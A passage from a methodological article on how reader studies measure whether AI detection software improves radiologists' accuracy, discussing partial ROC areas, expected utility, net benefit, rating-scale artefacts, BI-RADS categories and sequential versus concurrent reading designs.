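The area under the full ROC curve barely changed, but the partial area rose by the equivalent of an increase in average sensitivity from 63% to 71% over the range that matters most in screening. For three of the eight readers, the full area shrank after the check but the partial area grew. The pooled curves crossed at specificities of about 83% and 50%. Van Zelst and colleagues attribute the crossings to interpolation, because few low-suspicion findings remained after the check.

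This software check could only remove findings, so at any fixed threshold it could not raise sensitivity. It did reject some real cancers, because the software never marked four of them and the matching procedure wrongly rejected some readers' findings for four others. The partial area shows that the check still worked better than asking readers to be stricter, which would have found fewer cancers at the same specificity.

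The evidence for this benefit is modest, because only one of the three pooled comparisons reached significance at the 0.05 level, and that one narrowly. The radiologists never saw the software's output during the analysed readings. The result describes a filter applied afterwards, and radiologists who saw the marks might have responded differently. The curves were a variant of the ROC curve that leaves out false positive marks in patients with cancer, so that a reader gets no credit for marking the wrong place.

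The partial area also has a weakness, because it depends on the range investigators choose. If two curves cross near the edge of that range, a small change in it can reverse their ranking. Investigators who have already seen the curves could pick a range that favours their product, so they need to choose it beforehand.

### The best operating point

A partial area still gives equal weight to every threshold within its range. To find the best single threshold, investigators need to know how common the disease is and how much each kind of error matters.

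Let p be the share of patients with the disease, G the gain from detecting a diseased patient instead of missing the disease, and H the harm from a false alarm in a healthy patient. Compared with calling everyone negative, the average benefit per patient is

p × G × TPF − (1 − p) × H × FPF

Dividing by p × G does not change which operating point is best, and it leaves a simpler expression:

expected utility = TPF − β × FPF, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (H/G)

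The number β is the increase in sensitivity, in percentage points, needed to offset a one-point increase in the false positive fraction. If β is 2, a one-point increase in the false positive fraction is worthwhile only if sensitivity rises by more than two points. Operating points with equal utility lie on a straight line with slope β, and the best point on an ordinary outward-bending ROC curve is where the curve's slope equals β. The curve is steeper to the left of that point, so a more lenient threshold there increases utility. To the right, the curve is flatter, and the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of extra detections.

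For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and separation d, this condition gives

best threshold = d/2 + ln(β)/d

β is higher when a disease is rare, because many healthy patients could receive a false alarm, and lower when the disease is dangerous to miss.

The hardest quantity to measure is the ratio of G to H. *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) infers it from radiologists' behaviour in a large US trial of digital mammography. The paper assumes that radiologists already work at the best threshold, where the slope of the ROC curve equals β, and calculates the ratio from that slope and the prevalence of cancer. Its preferred estimate is 162, so detecting one cancer is worth as much as avoiding 162 false alarms. With a prevalence of 0.59%, β is close to 1. *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area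 Under the ROC Curve* (Abbey, Gallas and colleagues, 2014) uses a value of 1.03 for US screening. It defines expected utility as the highest value a reader's curve can reach, whichever threshold the reader used.

Applied to the invented products, β = 1.03 gives these utilities:

| | At the threshold used | At the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Unassisted** | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **With product A** | 0.52 | 0.54 |
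| **With product B** | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The best threshold without assistance is 0.77. The radiologist's threshold is 1.0 when working alone, which is slightly too strict, and 0.5 with product A, which is slightly too lenient. The extra false alarms with A almost exactly offset the benefit of the extra cancers found. Product B raises expected utility by 0.15 at the old threshold of 1.0, which is close to the best threshold for B.

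Whether A is better than unassisted reading at the old threshold depends on β. A adds as much to the false positive fraction as to sensitivity, so it is better if β is below 1 and worse if β is above 1. Under different assumptions, Abbey and colleagues obtained ratios from 66 to 227 in the 2013 analysis, which correspond to values of β from about 2.6 down to 0.7. A could therefore be clearly harmful or mildly helpful. B is better than unassisted reading for any β, because it adds detections without adding false alarms.

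Using this estimate to judge a threshold shift is also circular. The estimate is based on the assumption that radiologists' present threshold is the best one, so any move away from it will look like a mistake. A screening programme can use the estimate to help compare two curves, but not to determine whether its radiologists are too strict.

The answer depends on the setting, as Dutch data show. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, collected 40,829 ratings of suspicion from 21 radiologists during routine screening. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of examinations as abnormal. The researchers used the ratings to predict that flagging one percentage point more would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, and flagging one point less would find 0.65 fewer.

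These figures imply that lowering the threshold would add about 33 false alarms for each extra cancer found, and raising it would avoid about 14 for each extra cancer missed. If the Dutch threshold is best, detecting a cancer is worth between 14 and 33 false alarms, far fewer than the American 162. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the present threshold seems to optimize the trade-off, because the curve of cancers found bends sharply near that point. The bend shows where each further cancer found starts to bring more false alarms, but not how many are acceptable. By the American ratio, Dutch radiologists should flag more women. The comparison is rough, since the figures describe single readers and the Dutch programme uses two for every examination.

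### Does the choice of measure change the conclusion?

Since nobody knows β exactly, investigators can repeat the comparison for a range of values. Halpern, Albert and colleagues did this for values from 0.1 to 3.0 in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (1996), comparing the two curves in each pair with each curve at its own best operating point.

One of their data sets resembles a test of AI support, because readers interpreted head CT scans with and without extra information, the patient's clinical history. The AUC was 0.986 with the history and 0.939 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). The difference between the best operating points was significant for every value of β they tested between 0.1 and 1.5.

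The best points with and without the history were often far apart. At β = 0.1, the best false positive fraction was 0.18 with the history and 0.56 without it. Comparing sensitivities at the same false positive fraction would have put at least one kind of reading at a threshold other than its best. The same could happen with AI, since a radiologist whose discrimination improves may do best with a different threshold.

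In breast imaging, expected utility and AUC have mostly led to the same conclusions. Abbey and colleagues reanalysed six reader studies in 2014, one of them a test of software that scored how likely a breast abnormality was to be malignant. The readers' fitted ROC curves crossed in 59% of comparisons, which can make the two measures disagree, but AUC and expected utility differed in opposite directions in only 6%, and only where the differences were small. Both measures gave statistically significant results in the same comparisons. In the software study, AUC rose by 0.050 and expected utility by 0.079.

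This is good evidence that crossing curves alone rarely overturn a comparison of areas in mammography. It is much weaker evidence about threshold shifts, because both measures depend only on the curve. If radiologists started using product A, twice as many healthy women would be called back, but neither measure would change.

### The dispute over AUC

In *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) argue that AUC is the wrong main measure for products ready for clinical use. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including those no clinician would choose. It also ignores how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is, so using it "risks finding a new test worthless" when patients and doctors would value that test. Their argument implies that a threshold shift can itself be a benefit.

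They propose a measure called net benefit, which uses the changes in sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds that readers actually apply:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Here W is the number of additional false positives that people would accept for one additional true positive. The factor multiplying the change in specificity equals β, so net benefit is the change in expected utility between two actual operating points. It is positive if readers do better with the software.

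The complaint that AUC includes irrelevant thresholds does not apply to the comparison of A and B, because B's curve is higher everywhere. It does apply to product C, whose AUC is unchanged despite a 12-point gain in sensitivity at a false positive fraction of 0.10. A partial area under the curve would show this gain. The complaint also applies to the lung disease reader, whose AUC could rise by 0.063 without any change in decisions. A record of those decisions would show that nothing had changed for patients.

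Halligan and colleagues cite a survey in which, by their account, women would accept 500 false positives in mammography for one additional cancer detected. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a W of 500 makes β about 0.33. Product A then has a net benefit of 0.10, equivalent to the radiologist gaining ten percentage points of sensitivity with no additional false positives. By these values, a hospital that started using A would serve its patients better, but an analysis of AUC alone would miss the improvement because AUC does not change.

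The reply in defence of AUC is that readers can move their threshold without buying software. A radiologist told to be more lenient could reach A's operating point unassisted. With β at 0.33, that instruction could even do better than A, because the best unassisted threshold would be close to 0 and give an expected utility of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for A as used. Product B would reach 0.79 at the old threshold and 0.83 at its best one, and no instruction to an unassisted radiologist could match either figure.

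The Netherlands tried such an instruction after a simulation study in 2005, advising its screening radiologists to raise their recall rate from 1% to about 2%. By 2019 the rate was 2.33%. Programmes also switched from film to digital mammography in that period, so the advice may not account for the whole rise, but the Dutch experience suggests that a national programme can shift its threshold without AI. However, van der Waal and colleagues warn that radiologists who try to be more lenient may go too far. Software might move thresholds more reliably than advice does, but investigators would have to compare it with advice, instead of with ordinary reading, to show this.

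At the best unassisted threshold for the survey value of β = 0.33, the radiologist in the example would call back about half of all healthy women, compared with about 11% in the US benchmarks. Survey answers may not be a sound basis for setting a threshold. Expert judgement isn't reliable either. Halligan and colleagues set W at 3 after consulting clinicians for an earlier study of polyp-finding software, and later concluded that the true value was far higher.

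The two sides partly answer different questions. AUC is better for judging whether the software gives the radiologist useful information, because a pure threshold shift leaves it unchanged. Net benefit is better for judging whether patients are better off with the readings radiologists actually produce. Halligan and colleagues accept part of this distinction, since they consider AUC most useful in the early stages of assessing a test. They quote Zweig and Campbell, who regard prevalence and the decision threshold as properties of how a test is applied, not of the test itself.

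There is a stronger case for testing whether AI improves a radiologist's accuracy by comparing ROC curves than by measuring net benefit, provided the comparison concentrates on the range of thresholds in clinical use. Net benefit could be positive only because the reader's threshold shifted, as with product A. It also depends on the thresholds readers use in the laboratory, which Chakraborty considers a poor guide to practice.

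The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, which can be a partial area, for the primary analysis, and sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. It also recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than from the suspicion ratings. In its example procedure, the reader makes the decision and then immediately gives a rating consistent with it. Such a study would show an unchanged curve and a large shift in decisions with product A, and a higher curve and more cancers found with product B.

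## When do rating scales give a misleading curve?

A comparison of two ROC curves can be misleading when the ratings determine only a small part of a curve and the rest depends on the method used to draw it. Mallett and colleagues document this problem in their study of CT colonography, a CT scan of the colon used to find polyps, which can develop into cancer.

Ten radiologists read the scans of the same 107 patients with and without detection software. The two readings were two months apart, which was meant to let the radiologists forget each case. A panel of experienced radiologists, who also had the colonoscopy reports, judged that 60 patients had polyps and 47 did not. Mallett and colleagues closely examined the five of the ten readers who best illustrated the problems, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

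### Most patients had no score

Readers gave each suspected polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100. The instructions were to use 25 and above for confident findings and 1 to 24 for spots that were probably something else. But readers scored almost only the spots they believed were polyps, because even a normal colon shows many spots that could be polyps but aren't, and scoring them all was impractical. The investigators entered a zero for patients with no score and used the highest score for patients with several.

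Zero was the most common score for every reader, so the scores had two peaks, one at zero and one among the suspected polyps. Mallett and colleagues argue that this violates the binormal model, because no transformation of the scale can turn a spike of identical values into a bell curve. They compare the scores to rainfall records, which statisticians often model in two parts: whether it rains, and how much.

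A spike at the lowest rating does not necessarily distort the curve. In the lung disease ratings used earlier, half of the non-diseased cases had the lowest rating, and the binormal model treated them as one wide category without difficulty. The colon study's curves were misleading because too many patients shared the zero rating. These included 80 to 100% of the patients whom a reader correctly called normal, as well as the patients whose polyps the reader missed. Only about 16 to 50 of the 107 patients (15 to 47%) influenced the shape of a reader's curve.

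Scores of zero also hide one way software could help. If a reader has already given a healthy patient a zero, the score cannot go any lower when the software reassures the reader.

### One reader, three areas

Mallett and colleagues calculated each reader's unassisted AUC in three ways. The "proper" binormal model is a variant of the ordinary one.

| Reader | Empirical AUC | Binormal AUC | Proper binormal AUC |
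|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | no result | no result | 1 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

Reader 2 appears either mediocre or excellent, depending on the method. The gap of 0.215 is about three times the 0.07 that Mallett and colleagues consider typical between two tests in published studies.

Suppose a reader marks polyps in 30 of the 60 patients who have them and in 2 of the 47 who do not, 2 being the median number of false positive patients per reader in the unassisted readings. The most lenient threshold available is "any score above zero", which gives a false positive fraction of 0.04 and a true positive fraction of 0.50. The next operating point is (1, 1), so 96% of the horizontal axis has no data. The empirical method joins these two points with a straight line. The binormal method extends a curve fitted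 to a few points near the left edge, and a small change in the estimated bend of that curve makes a large difference to the area.

The empirical AUC values are low because many of the compared pairs are tied. The 60 diseased and 47 non-diseased patients make 2,820 pairs, and in 1,350 of them both patients have a score of zero, so each of these pairs counts as half. Depending on the scores of the two false positives, the AUC can range only from 0.718 to 0.739. An empirical AUC from such data is therefore close to the average of the reader's sensitivity and specificity, here 0.729, and the confidence scores hardly affect it.

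### Two false alarms and an area of 0.96

The fitted area under the curve (AUC) can depend heavily on the scores of a few false positive patients. Reader 4, using the software, had two such patients, scored 40 and 50, and an AUC of 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96. Changing them to 20 and 70 instead gave an AUC of 0.92.

No diagnosis changed, and scores of 70 would mean that the reader was more confident in two wrong answers. Raising a healthy patient's score can never increase the area calculated by comparing pairs. It can increase the fitted area, because the curve's last observed point stays the same while the path to it changes. When the false positives have low scores, most true positives rank above them, so the curve rises mostly at the start, is nearly flat by the last point, and continues nearly flat in the fit. When the false positives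 have high scores, more true positives rank below them, so the curve is still rising steeply at the last point and the fit continues the rise.

Without the software, reader 4 raised no false alarms, so every observed operating point was on the left edge of the plot. Statisticians call such data degenerate. The ordinary binormal program found no fit. The proper binormal program returned an AUC of 1, because a curve that runs up the left edge to the top corner passes through every point. Yet this reader had missed at least 13% of the patients with polyps, since sensitivity was 13 percentage points higher with the software. The AUC could not rise with this improvement because it was already at its maximum.

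| Reader | Change in sensitivity with software | Change in specificity | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +4 points | rose |
| 2 | +21 points | −15 points | fell |
| 3 | +22 points | −11 points | fell |
| 4 | +13 points | −4 points | fell |
| 5 | +21 points | −8 points | rose |

Extrapolation probably explains the results for readers 2 and 3 as well. Their unassisted curves had fitted areas of about 0.9, estimated from very few false alarms. With the software, reader 2 raised false alarms for about seven more healthy patients. These extra false alarms extended the observed part of the curve to the right and probably lowered the fit, which had been higher than the data supported.

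Mallett and colleagues conclude that the software improved the diagnoses of readers 2 to 5, because patients and doctors value extra detections more than they mind extra false alarms. These readers' ratings leave most of the curve blank, so they can't show whether the readers also discriminated better.

### Is the colon study unusual?

Halligan and colleagues describe the same two-peaked scores and extrapolated curves, but they draw on a colonography study by the same group, so their account is not independent confirmation. Other evidence suggests that the problem is more widespread. Mallett and colleagues cite Gur's review of several of his own detection studies, in which, with a few exceptions, more than 90% of the ratings were below 11 or above 89 on a 100-point scale. The binormal fit was also abandoned in another colonography study because the scores were so far from normal.

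A spike can occur even when readers have to rate every case. *Estimating Screening-Mammography Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves from Stratified Random Samples* reproduces the ratings from a large US trial of digital mammography, which used a seven-point scale. Radiologists gave the lowest rating to 77% of the 42,236 women without cancer and to 37% of the 334 women with it. The most lenient operating point is therefore at an FPF of 0.23 and a TPF of 0.63, and the data do not show the shape of the curve to the right of that point.

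Rating scales are less likely to give a misleading curve when every image contains a lesion, because readers always have something to rate and judge only whether it is malignant. The AUC is therefore usually easier to trust in studies of software that classifies lesions than in studies of software that finds them.

### Remedies and their limits

The ordinary binormal curve dips below the diagonal line that represents guessing whenever the two distributions of suspicion differ in spread. The proper binormal model corrects this known flaw. For the lung disease ratings, the dip, or hook, occurs at an FPF of about 0.9996, too close to the corner to matter, but in other data it is large. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* cites Pan and Metz's observation that hooks do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data, which suggests that they are artefacts. Reader 5's binormal AUC of 0.469,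 worse than guessing, is hard to believe for the same reason.

The proper model ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, the probability of a given level of suspicion among diseased cases divided by its probability among non-diseased cases. The slope of the curve equals this ratio, so the slope falls steadily from left to right and the curve never crosses the diagonal.

Early software for the proper model was unstable. *Reliable and Computationally Efficient Maximum-Likelihood Estimation of "Proper" Binormal ROC Curves* (Pesce and Metz, 2007) introduced a new algorithm that found a fit for each of several million real and simulated data sets. Its estimates were slightly too high in small samples. For a strongly skewed curve with a true AUC of 0.85, the average estimate was 0.867 with 25 diseased and 25 non-diseased cases, and 0.856 with 100 of each. The ratings in these simulations were finely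 graded and came from the same model that the program fitted, so they provide little evidence about how it handles spikes of zeros. A fitted curve can still be wrong, as reader 4's perfect score shows.

The empirical area needs no model, but Pesce and Metz warn that it can be strongly biased when ratings fall into categories. A spike of zeros causes a worse problem for studies of AI support, because the empirical area then depends on the reader's threshold for calling a patient positive. Suppose the invented reader's suspicion follows two normal distributions with equal spread, and the reader scores only the patients called positive. A sensitivity of 50% at a false positive fraction of 0.04 implies a true AUC of about 0.89, but the empirical AUC is about 0.73. Suppose software then makes the reader more lenient without improving discrimination, so that the false positive fraction rises to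 0.15 and sensitivity to 75%. The empirical AUC rises by 0.10, to about 0.83.

Investigators could also use a partial area, which compares only the part of the curve they observed. In the colon study, though, the ten readers' points covered slightly different ranges with and without the software, so no single range suited all of them.

Publishing the distribution of scores would let others judge how much of a curve rests on data, though it would not repair the curve. Mallett and colleagues found only two papers that showed individual readers' scores and one that showed them for a whole group. They also report that FDA guidance asks for both parametric and non-parametric estimates, which can be checked against each other. If the two differ by more than the improvement claimed for an AI product, the ratings are too weak to support the claim.

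A more direct remedy is to change the ratings themselves. Some investigators train readers to spread their scores across the whole scale. Gur objects that readers trained this way may no longer behave as they do in the clinic, and Mallett and colleagues agree. When readers must give a finely graded confidence score for a clear abnormality, the score may reflect how large or subtle the abnormality is. In the colon study, scores were associated with polyp size. Chakraborty's two-question method, a yes-or-no decision followed by low, medium or high confidence, avoids some of these problems. Readers rate the whole patient, so a reader who finds nothing still has three levels to choose from. The method helps only if readers use those levels, and many may answer "no, high confidence" for nearly every normal scan.

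### A hundred levels or six?

Metz and Robert Wagner recommended scales with many levels, such as 0 to 100, and many newer studies have followed them. In *Ratings Paradigm*, Chakraborty reviews their arguments and disagrees. One is that a fine scale does no harm, since investigators should record data more precisely than the noise in them. Another is that people can make fine distinctions, for instance between faces. A fine scale also produces degenerate data less often.

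Chakraborty replies by citing Irwin Pollack's hearing experiments, which George Miller's 1956 paper on the number seven made famous. Pollack played single tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz and asked listeners to identify each by number. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often made mistakes with five or more. Their answers carried about 2.3 bits of information, enough to identify about five tones (2^2.3) perfectly. Miller put the upper limit at 2.5 bits, or about six tones. Changing the frequency range by a factor of about 20 made little difference. People can recognize hundreds of faces because faces differ in many respects at once, but a suspicion rating has only one dimension.

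Berbaum and colleagues argued in 2002 that cooperative readers given a 100-point scale think in a few steps, such as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and then scatter their answers around those values. Chakraborty suspects the same and adds that experts dislike fine scales. Robert Fraser, a chest radiologist he worked with, refused to use more than four ratings.

The hearing experiments do not settle how many rating levels an ROC study can use. Pollack's listeners had to identify each tone, while an ROC curve requires only that diseased cases tend to rank above non-diseased ones. If a reader can distinguish only six levels and scatters ratings at random within each, the scatter breaks ties at random. A tie between a diseased and a non-diseased case counts as half a point in the empirical AUC, and a randomly broken tie also averages half a point, so the scatter does not systematically change the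 AUC. Chakraborty also acknowledges that he could not find any study of how many levels a reader of medical images can use consistently.

The argument that fine scales prevent degenerate data is also weak. The colon study used a 100-point scale, but reader 4's ratings were still degenerate because there were no false positives to rank. Chakraborty points out that newer fitting methods can handle degenerate data, and that changing radiologists' behaviour to suit the software is dubious.

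*Rating scales for observer performance studies* (Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz, 2010) compares BI-RADS categories with a nine-point scale. Eight radiologists read 300 screening mammograms, 66 of them with cancer, first without and then with detection software. They gave each case a BI-RADS category and rated suspicious lesions on the nine-point scale. Both scales gave similar AUCs, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower with nine points. This favours nine levels over the few that some of these radiologists used in BI-RADS. It does not show that 100 levels are better than nine, and six may be enough if radiologists use them well.

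### Can BI-RADS categories form a curve?

Every mammography report in the United States contains a BI-RADS category, so these categories could provide ROC data from hundreds of thousands of real examinations without a laboratory study or an unfamiliar rating scale. Jiang and Metz (2010), in *BI-RADS Data Should Not Be Used to Estimate ROC Curves*, advise against this use in screening mammography. They made hypothetical changes to the results of a then-recent study and concluded that the categories are not a reliable basis for a curve.

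An ROC curve requires rating categories that run from least to most suspicious, and the BI-RADS categories do not. Jiang and Metz hold that neither category 1 (no finding) nor category 2 (a benign finding) expresses any suspicion of cancer, so they cannot be separate steps on the scale. Mallett and colleagues make the same objection. Category 0, "needs additional imaging", has no obvious place in the order.

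Chakraborty defends the order that Barlow and colleagues used in 2004 for the screening mammograms of 124 radiologists. A later study of computer-aided detection, by Fenton and colleagues, adopted it too. The order places category 0 between 3 and 4, and splits category 3 according to how soon the radiologist wanted follow-up:

| BI-RADS category, in Barlow's order | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
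|---|---|---|---|
| 1: normal | 356,030 | 296 | 0.83 |
| 2: benign finding | 56,614 | 81 | 1.43 |
| 3: probably benign, normal or short-term follow-up | 8,692 | 65 | 7.48 |
| 3+: probably benign, immediate follow-up | 3,094 | 45 | 14.54 |
| 0: needs additional imaging | 42,823 | 1,381 | 32.25 |
| 4: suspicious | 2,022 | 335 | 165.68 |
| 5: highly suggestive of malignancy | 237 | 199 | 839.66 |

The cancer rate rises with each category in this order. Chakraborty argues that cases should be ranked by how likely they are to be diseased, and that this order does so. Cancer was more common in category 2 than in category 1, and other research links benign breast disease to a higher risk of cancer. Category 0 has a high rate because radiologists often ask for more views when they see something suspicious on an imperfect image. He also notes that proper binormal software reorders ratings by likelihood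 ratio, and argues that it is illogical to accept this from a program but object when a researcher does it openly.

Dutch data support ranking BI-RADS category 0 below categories 4 and 5. In a screening programme in the Amsterdam region, cancer was present in 14.1% of women in category 0, 39.1% in category 4 and 92.9% in category 5, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *BI-RADS aids Dutch breast cancer screening, workup*. The data don't show whether category 0 belongs above category 3, because the underlying study, *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)*, excluded category 3 from its final analysis. Dutch screening does not offer the short-interval follow-up that category 3 implies.

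The disputed choices change the empirical AUC calculated from Chakraborty's table. It is 0.885 with the categories in Barlow's order. Merging categories 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.880, and moving category 0 below category 3 lowers it to 0.875. These differences are small when describing radiologists' accuracy in general, but they matter more when testing AI support, because some products may bring gains of that size. Software that marks harmless spots could also lead radiologists to mention them in their reports, which would move women from category 1 to category 2 without any change in suspicion.

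Ordering the ratings by cancer rate is also weak because it uses knowledge of which cases were cancer to arrange the ratings under test. This ordering guarantees that the empirical curve bends outwards, so the good shape of Barlow's curves is little evidence for the method. With nearly 470,000 mammograms, chance has almost no influence on the order, but it could have a large influence in a reader study of 300 cases. Fitting the order separately to assisted and unassisted readings would then favour whichever set of ratings was noisier. Investigators who use the categories should therefore take the order from earlier data.

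The most serious limitation may be that category 0 includes 57% of all the cancers in the table. If AI support makes a radiologist far more certain about a woman with one of these cancers, but the radiologist still recommends more imaging, the category does not change. Two of the eight radiologists in the study by Nishikawa and colleagues used only categories 0, 1 and 2, which leaves at most two useful operating points, or only one if categories 1 and 2 are treated as equal.

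These objections mainly concern screening. When radiologists assess a known lesion, they usually don't use category 0, and the remaining categories are in order of increasing suspicion. *Potential Effect of Different Radiologist Reporting Methods on Studies Showing Benefit of CAD* reanalyses a study in which ten observers judged breast lesions on mammograms and ultrasound, first without software and then with it. The average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.93 when calculated from BI-RADS categories, and from 0.87 to 0.92 from the observers' estimates of the probability of malignancy.

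### One cutoff for every reader

Many studies calculate sensitivity and specificity from 0-to-100 scores by counting every score above a fixed number as positive. In *Potential Effect of Different Radiologist Reporting Methods on Studies Showing Benefit of CAD*, ten observers also decided whether to recommend a biopsy. Comparing these decisions with their scores shows how misleading it is to apply the same cutoff to every reader when readers use the scale differently.

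For each observer, the investigators looked for the probability estimate that best reproduced the biopsy decisions. It averaged 17% for the five breast radiologists and 44% for the five fellows, doctors in specialist training. A lesion that a fellow rated at 30% would usually not go to biopsy, while the same rating from a breast radiologist usually meant that it would. A common cutoff of 20% distorts both groups:

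| Unassisted reading | Breast radiologists: sensitivity, specificity | Fellows: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Actual biopsy decisions | 0.93, 0.57 | 0.83, 0.75 |
| Fixed cutoff of 20% | 0.86, 0.64 | 0.95, 0.33 |
| Each observer's own cutoff | 0.91, 0.59 | 0.82, 0.76 |

In their actual decisions, the breast radiologists detected more cancers than the fellows but also ordered more unnecessary biopsies. The fixed cutoff on the rating scale reverses this comparison, making the fellows appear too quick to order biopsies.

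The choice of cutoff also affects whether the software appears to help. In the actual decisions of all ten observers, sensitivity rose by 0.05 with the software (P = 0.005), and specificity did not change significantly. Neither measure improved significantly with the fixed cutoff, but both did with individual cutoffs. Individual cutoffs are clearly better than a common one, but they still gave a larger gain in specificity than the decisions did (0.07 compared with 0.03), a problem that recording the decisions avoids.

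In *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, Schalekamp, van Ginneken and colleagues (2014) had five radiologists and two residents look for a fungal infection in 210 lungs, with and without software that removes the ribs from the X-ray image. The readers were encouraged to use the full range of scores but were not told what any score meant. At a fixed cutoff score of 50, one resident's sensitivity rose from 15% to 64% with the software, and the other's from 64% to 69%.

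The first resident may have overlooked many infections without the software, or may have noticed them and scored them at 40, then raised the scores to 60 when the processed image made them clearer. Both would look the same at the cutoff. Average AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.853 (P = 0.01). Because images on which a reader saw no lesion received no score, and the investigators used a non-parametric method, some of that gain could have come from readers marking more images, as in the invented example above.

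### Confidence, accuracy and the number on the screen

A reader's average confidence rating for diseased cases can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a reader rates two diseased cases 60 each and two healthy cases 50 each. Every diseased case ranks above every healthy one, so the AUC is 1. With AI support, the reader rates the diseased cases 100 and 40 and leaves the healthy ones at 50. The average rating for diseased cases rises from 60 to 70, but the AUC falls to 0.5.

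The word "confidence" is ambiguous. Mallett and colleagues cite work by Harrington, who asked radiologists what "high confidence" meant and received ten different interpretations, including good image quality, an obvious finding, a familiar finding and trust in one's own judgement. A display that makes a finding more obvious could therefore raise some readers' scores without making them more certain that the finding is disease.

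*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Study for Performance Evaluation of High-Risk Thyroid Ultrasound* is an example of how such scores can be overinterpreted. Nineteen readers scored 265 images for malignancy with and without computer-aided detection. With it, the average score for benign cases fell from 35.0 to 31.2, while the average for malignant cases stayed at about 55. The standard deviation between readers fell from 19.0 to 16.3. The paper interprets this as greater confidence among readers, but a smaller spread shows only that their scores were more alike, which can happen even when the readers are wrong. The study's partial area under the ROC curve is better evidence of improved accuracy. For specificities between 70% and 100%, it rose from 0.127 to 0.155, equivalent to an increase in average sensitivity from 42% to 52% over that range.

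If an AI product displays a score, such as 87, a reader may enter a number close to it. The ratings would then partly reproduce the software's ranking of the cases, and the assisted curve could improve more than the reader's decisions do. The fall in spread in the thyroid result is consistent with readers moving their ratings towards a score they had all seen, but also with the software helping them agree about the images.

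On average, observers in the biopsy study seem to have used the scale in much the same way with and without the software. The average score at which they switched to recommending a biopsy was 31% without it and 32% with it, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −2 to 5 percentage points. This is indirect evidence from ten people, and neither study isolated the effect of the displayed number. A direct test would show the same marks to all readers, add the software's score for only half of them, and compare the ratings at which each group's decisions change.

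## How should readings with and without AI be arranged?

In a fair comparison, assisted and unassisted readings differ only in whether the radiologist sees the AI's output. This is difficult to arrange because a radiologist's first reading of an image can influence the second. Investigators can show the output immediately after an unassisted reading, leave several weeks between the two readings, or use different cases for each.

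### Rate, see the output, rate again

In a sequential design, the radiologist rates each image without AI, then sees the AI's output and rates the image again before moving on to the next case. The radiologist gives both ratings on the same day, so day-to-day inconsistency in their readings hardly affects the comparison.

Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010) measured this advantage in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*. They analysed two studies of detection software, one with three radiologists and 200 chest X-rays and the other with 19 observers and 100 CT scans of the colon. The observers read the cases sequentially, and also read them without the software in a separate session. In the colon study, the correlation between unassisted and assisted scores was 0.94 within the sequential reading and 0.71 across sessions. The 95% confidence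 interval for the gain in AUC was about 0.02 wide with the sequential comparison and 0.04 wide with the comparison across sessions.

The main remaining bias comes from the second look. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 cancers at first, would find 74 by simply looking again, and finds 80 by looking again with AI. A sequential study would show a gain of ten percentage points, but the software accounts for only six. A hospital that uses the product in the same way would also gain all ten points, but four of them would come from looking again and don't require the software. Investigators could separate the two effects by asking readers to look again at some cases without the AI's output.

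Readers may also hold back on the first rating because they know they will get help from the software afterward. The FDA calls this undercalling and warns that it would exaggerate the software's benefit. The agency suggests withholding the second reading for a random fraction of cases and telling the reader only after the first rating. The selection differs for each reader, so every case still gets assisted readings from someone.

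Obuchowski and colleagues found no sign of undercalling. Unassisted observers did slightly better in the sequential reading than in the separate session, perhaps because they were competing with the software. In the colon study, sensitivity was 46.6% in the separate unassisted session, 48.7% in the sequential unassisted reading and 52.1% with the software. The gain was therefore 5.5 points over the separate session and 3.4 points over the sequential reading. They conclude that the estimated effect is similar in both designs. That is fair for AUC, where the two unassisted readings differed by only 0.005, but less convincing for sensitivity, where the gain was more than a third smaller in the sequential design.

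### When the output is visible from the start

In concurrent reading, the AI's output is on the screen from the start. A sequential study cannot establish how well a product works when used this way, because its readers search the whole image before they see the AI's marks, which concurrent readers cannot do.

In an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, readers using detection software concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*.

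A hypothetical example shows how this could erase a benefit. A radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. The software marks 60 cancers, including ten that the radiologist would miss. In a sequential reading, the radiologist adds those ten to the original 80, for a total of 90. With the marks visible from the start, the radiologist accepts all 60 marked cancers but searches the rest of the image less carefully, and finds only 20 of the 30 unmarked cancers they would have found alone. The total is again 80, so the software has no effect on sensitivity.

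According to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* (2008), an FDA advisory panel recommended that manufacturers of detection software for mammography test both concurrent and sequential reading. The FDA's current guidance recommends a sequential design for products intended only as a second reader and a crossover design for those intended for concurrent use.

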